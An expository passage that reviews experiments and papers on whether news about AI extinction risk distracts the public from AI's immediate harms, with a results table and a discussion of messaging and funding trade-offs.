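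Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

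The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The next table shows how those ratings changed and whether each change remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

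| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May 2024 | Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| May 2024 | Their impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | +0.14 | No |
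| June 2024 | Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| June 2024 | Their impact if they occurred (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predict, and it did not reappear in the larger experiment a month later. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term.

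The experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, the results also leave open whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding and regulation. Although a reader can worry about two things at once, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money.

Messages about extinction may also have less effect than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. Of the harms it covered,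 human extinction increased people's willingness to act the least, scoring 14 out of 100. A message that moves few people is unlikely to draw many away from other causes, but it may also be a poor way to prevent extinction.

The choice between reducing present harms and preventing later catastrophes matters less if the harms help cause the catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. A programme that reduces disinformation would then help people now and make a later crisis easier to survive. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A funder who cares mainly about extinction would need such an estimate before choosing the programme over direct work on the safety of advanced AI.
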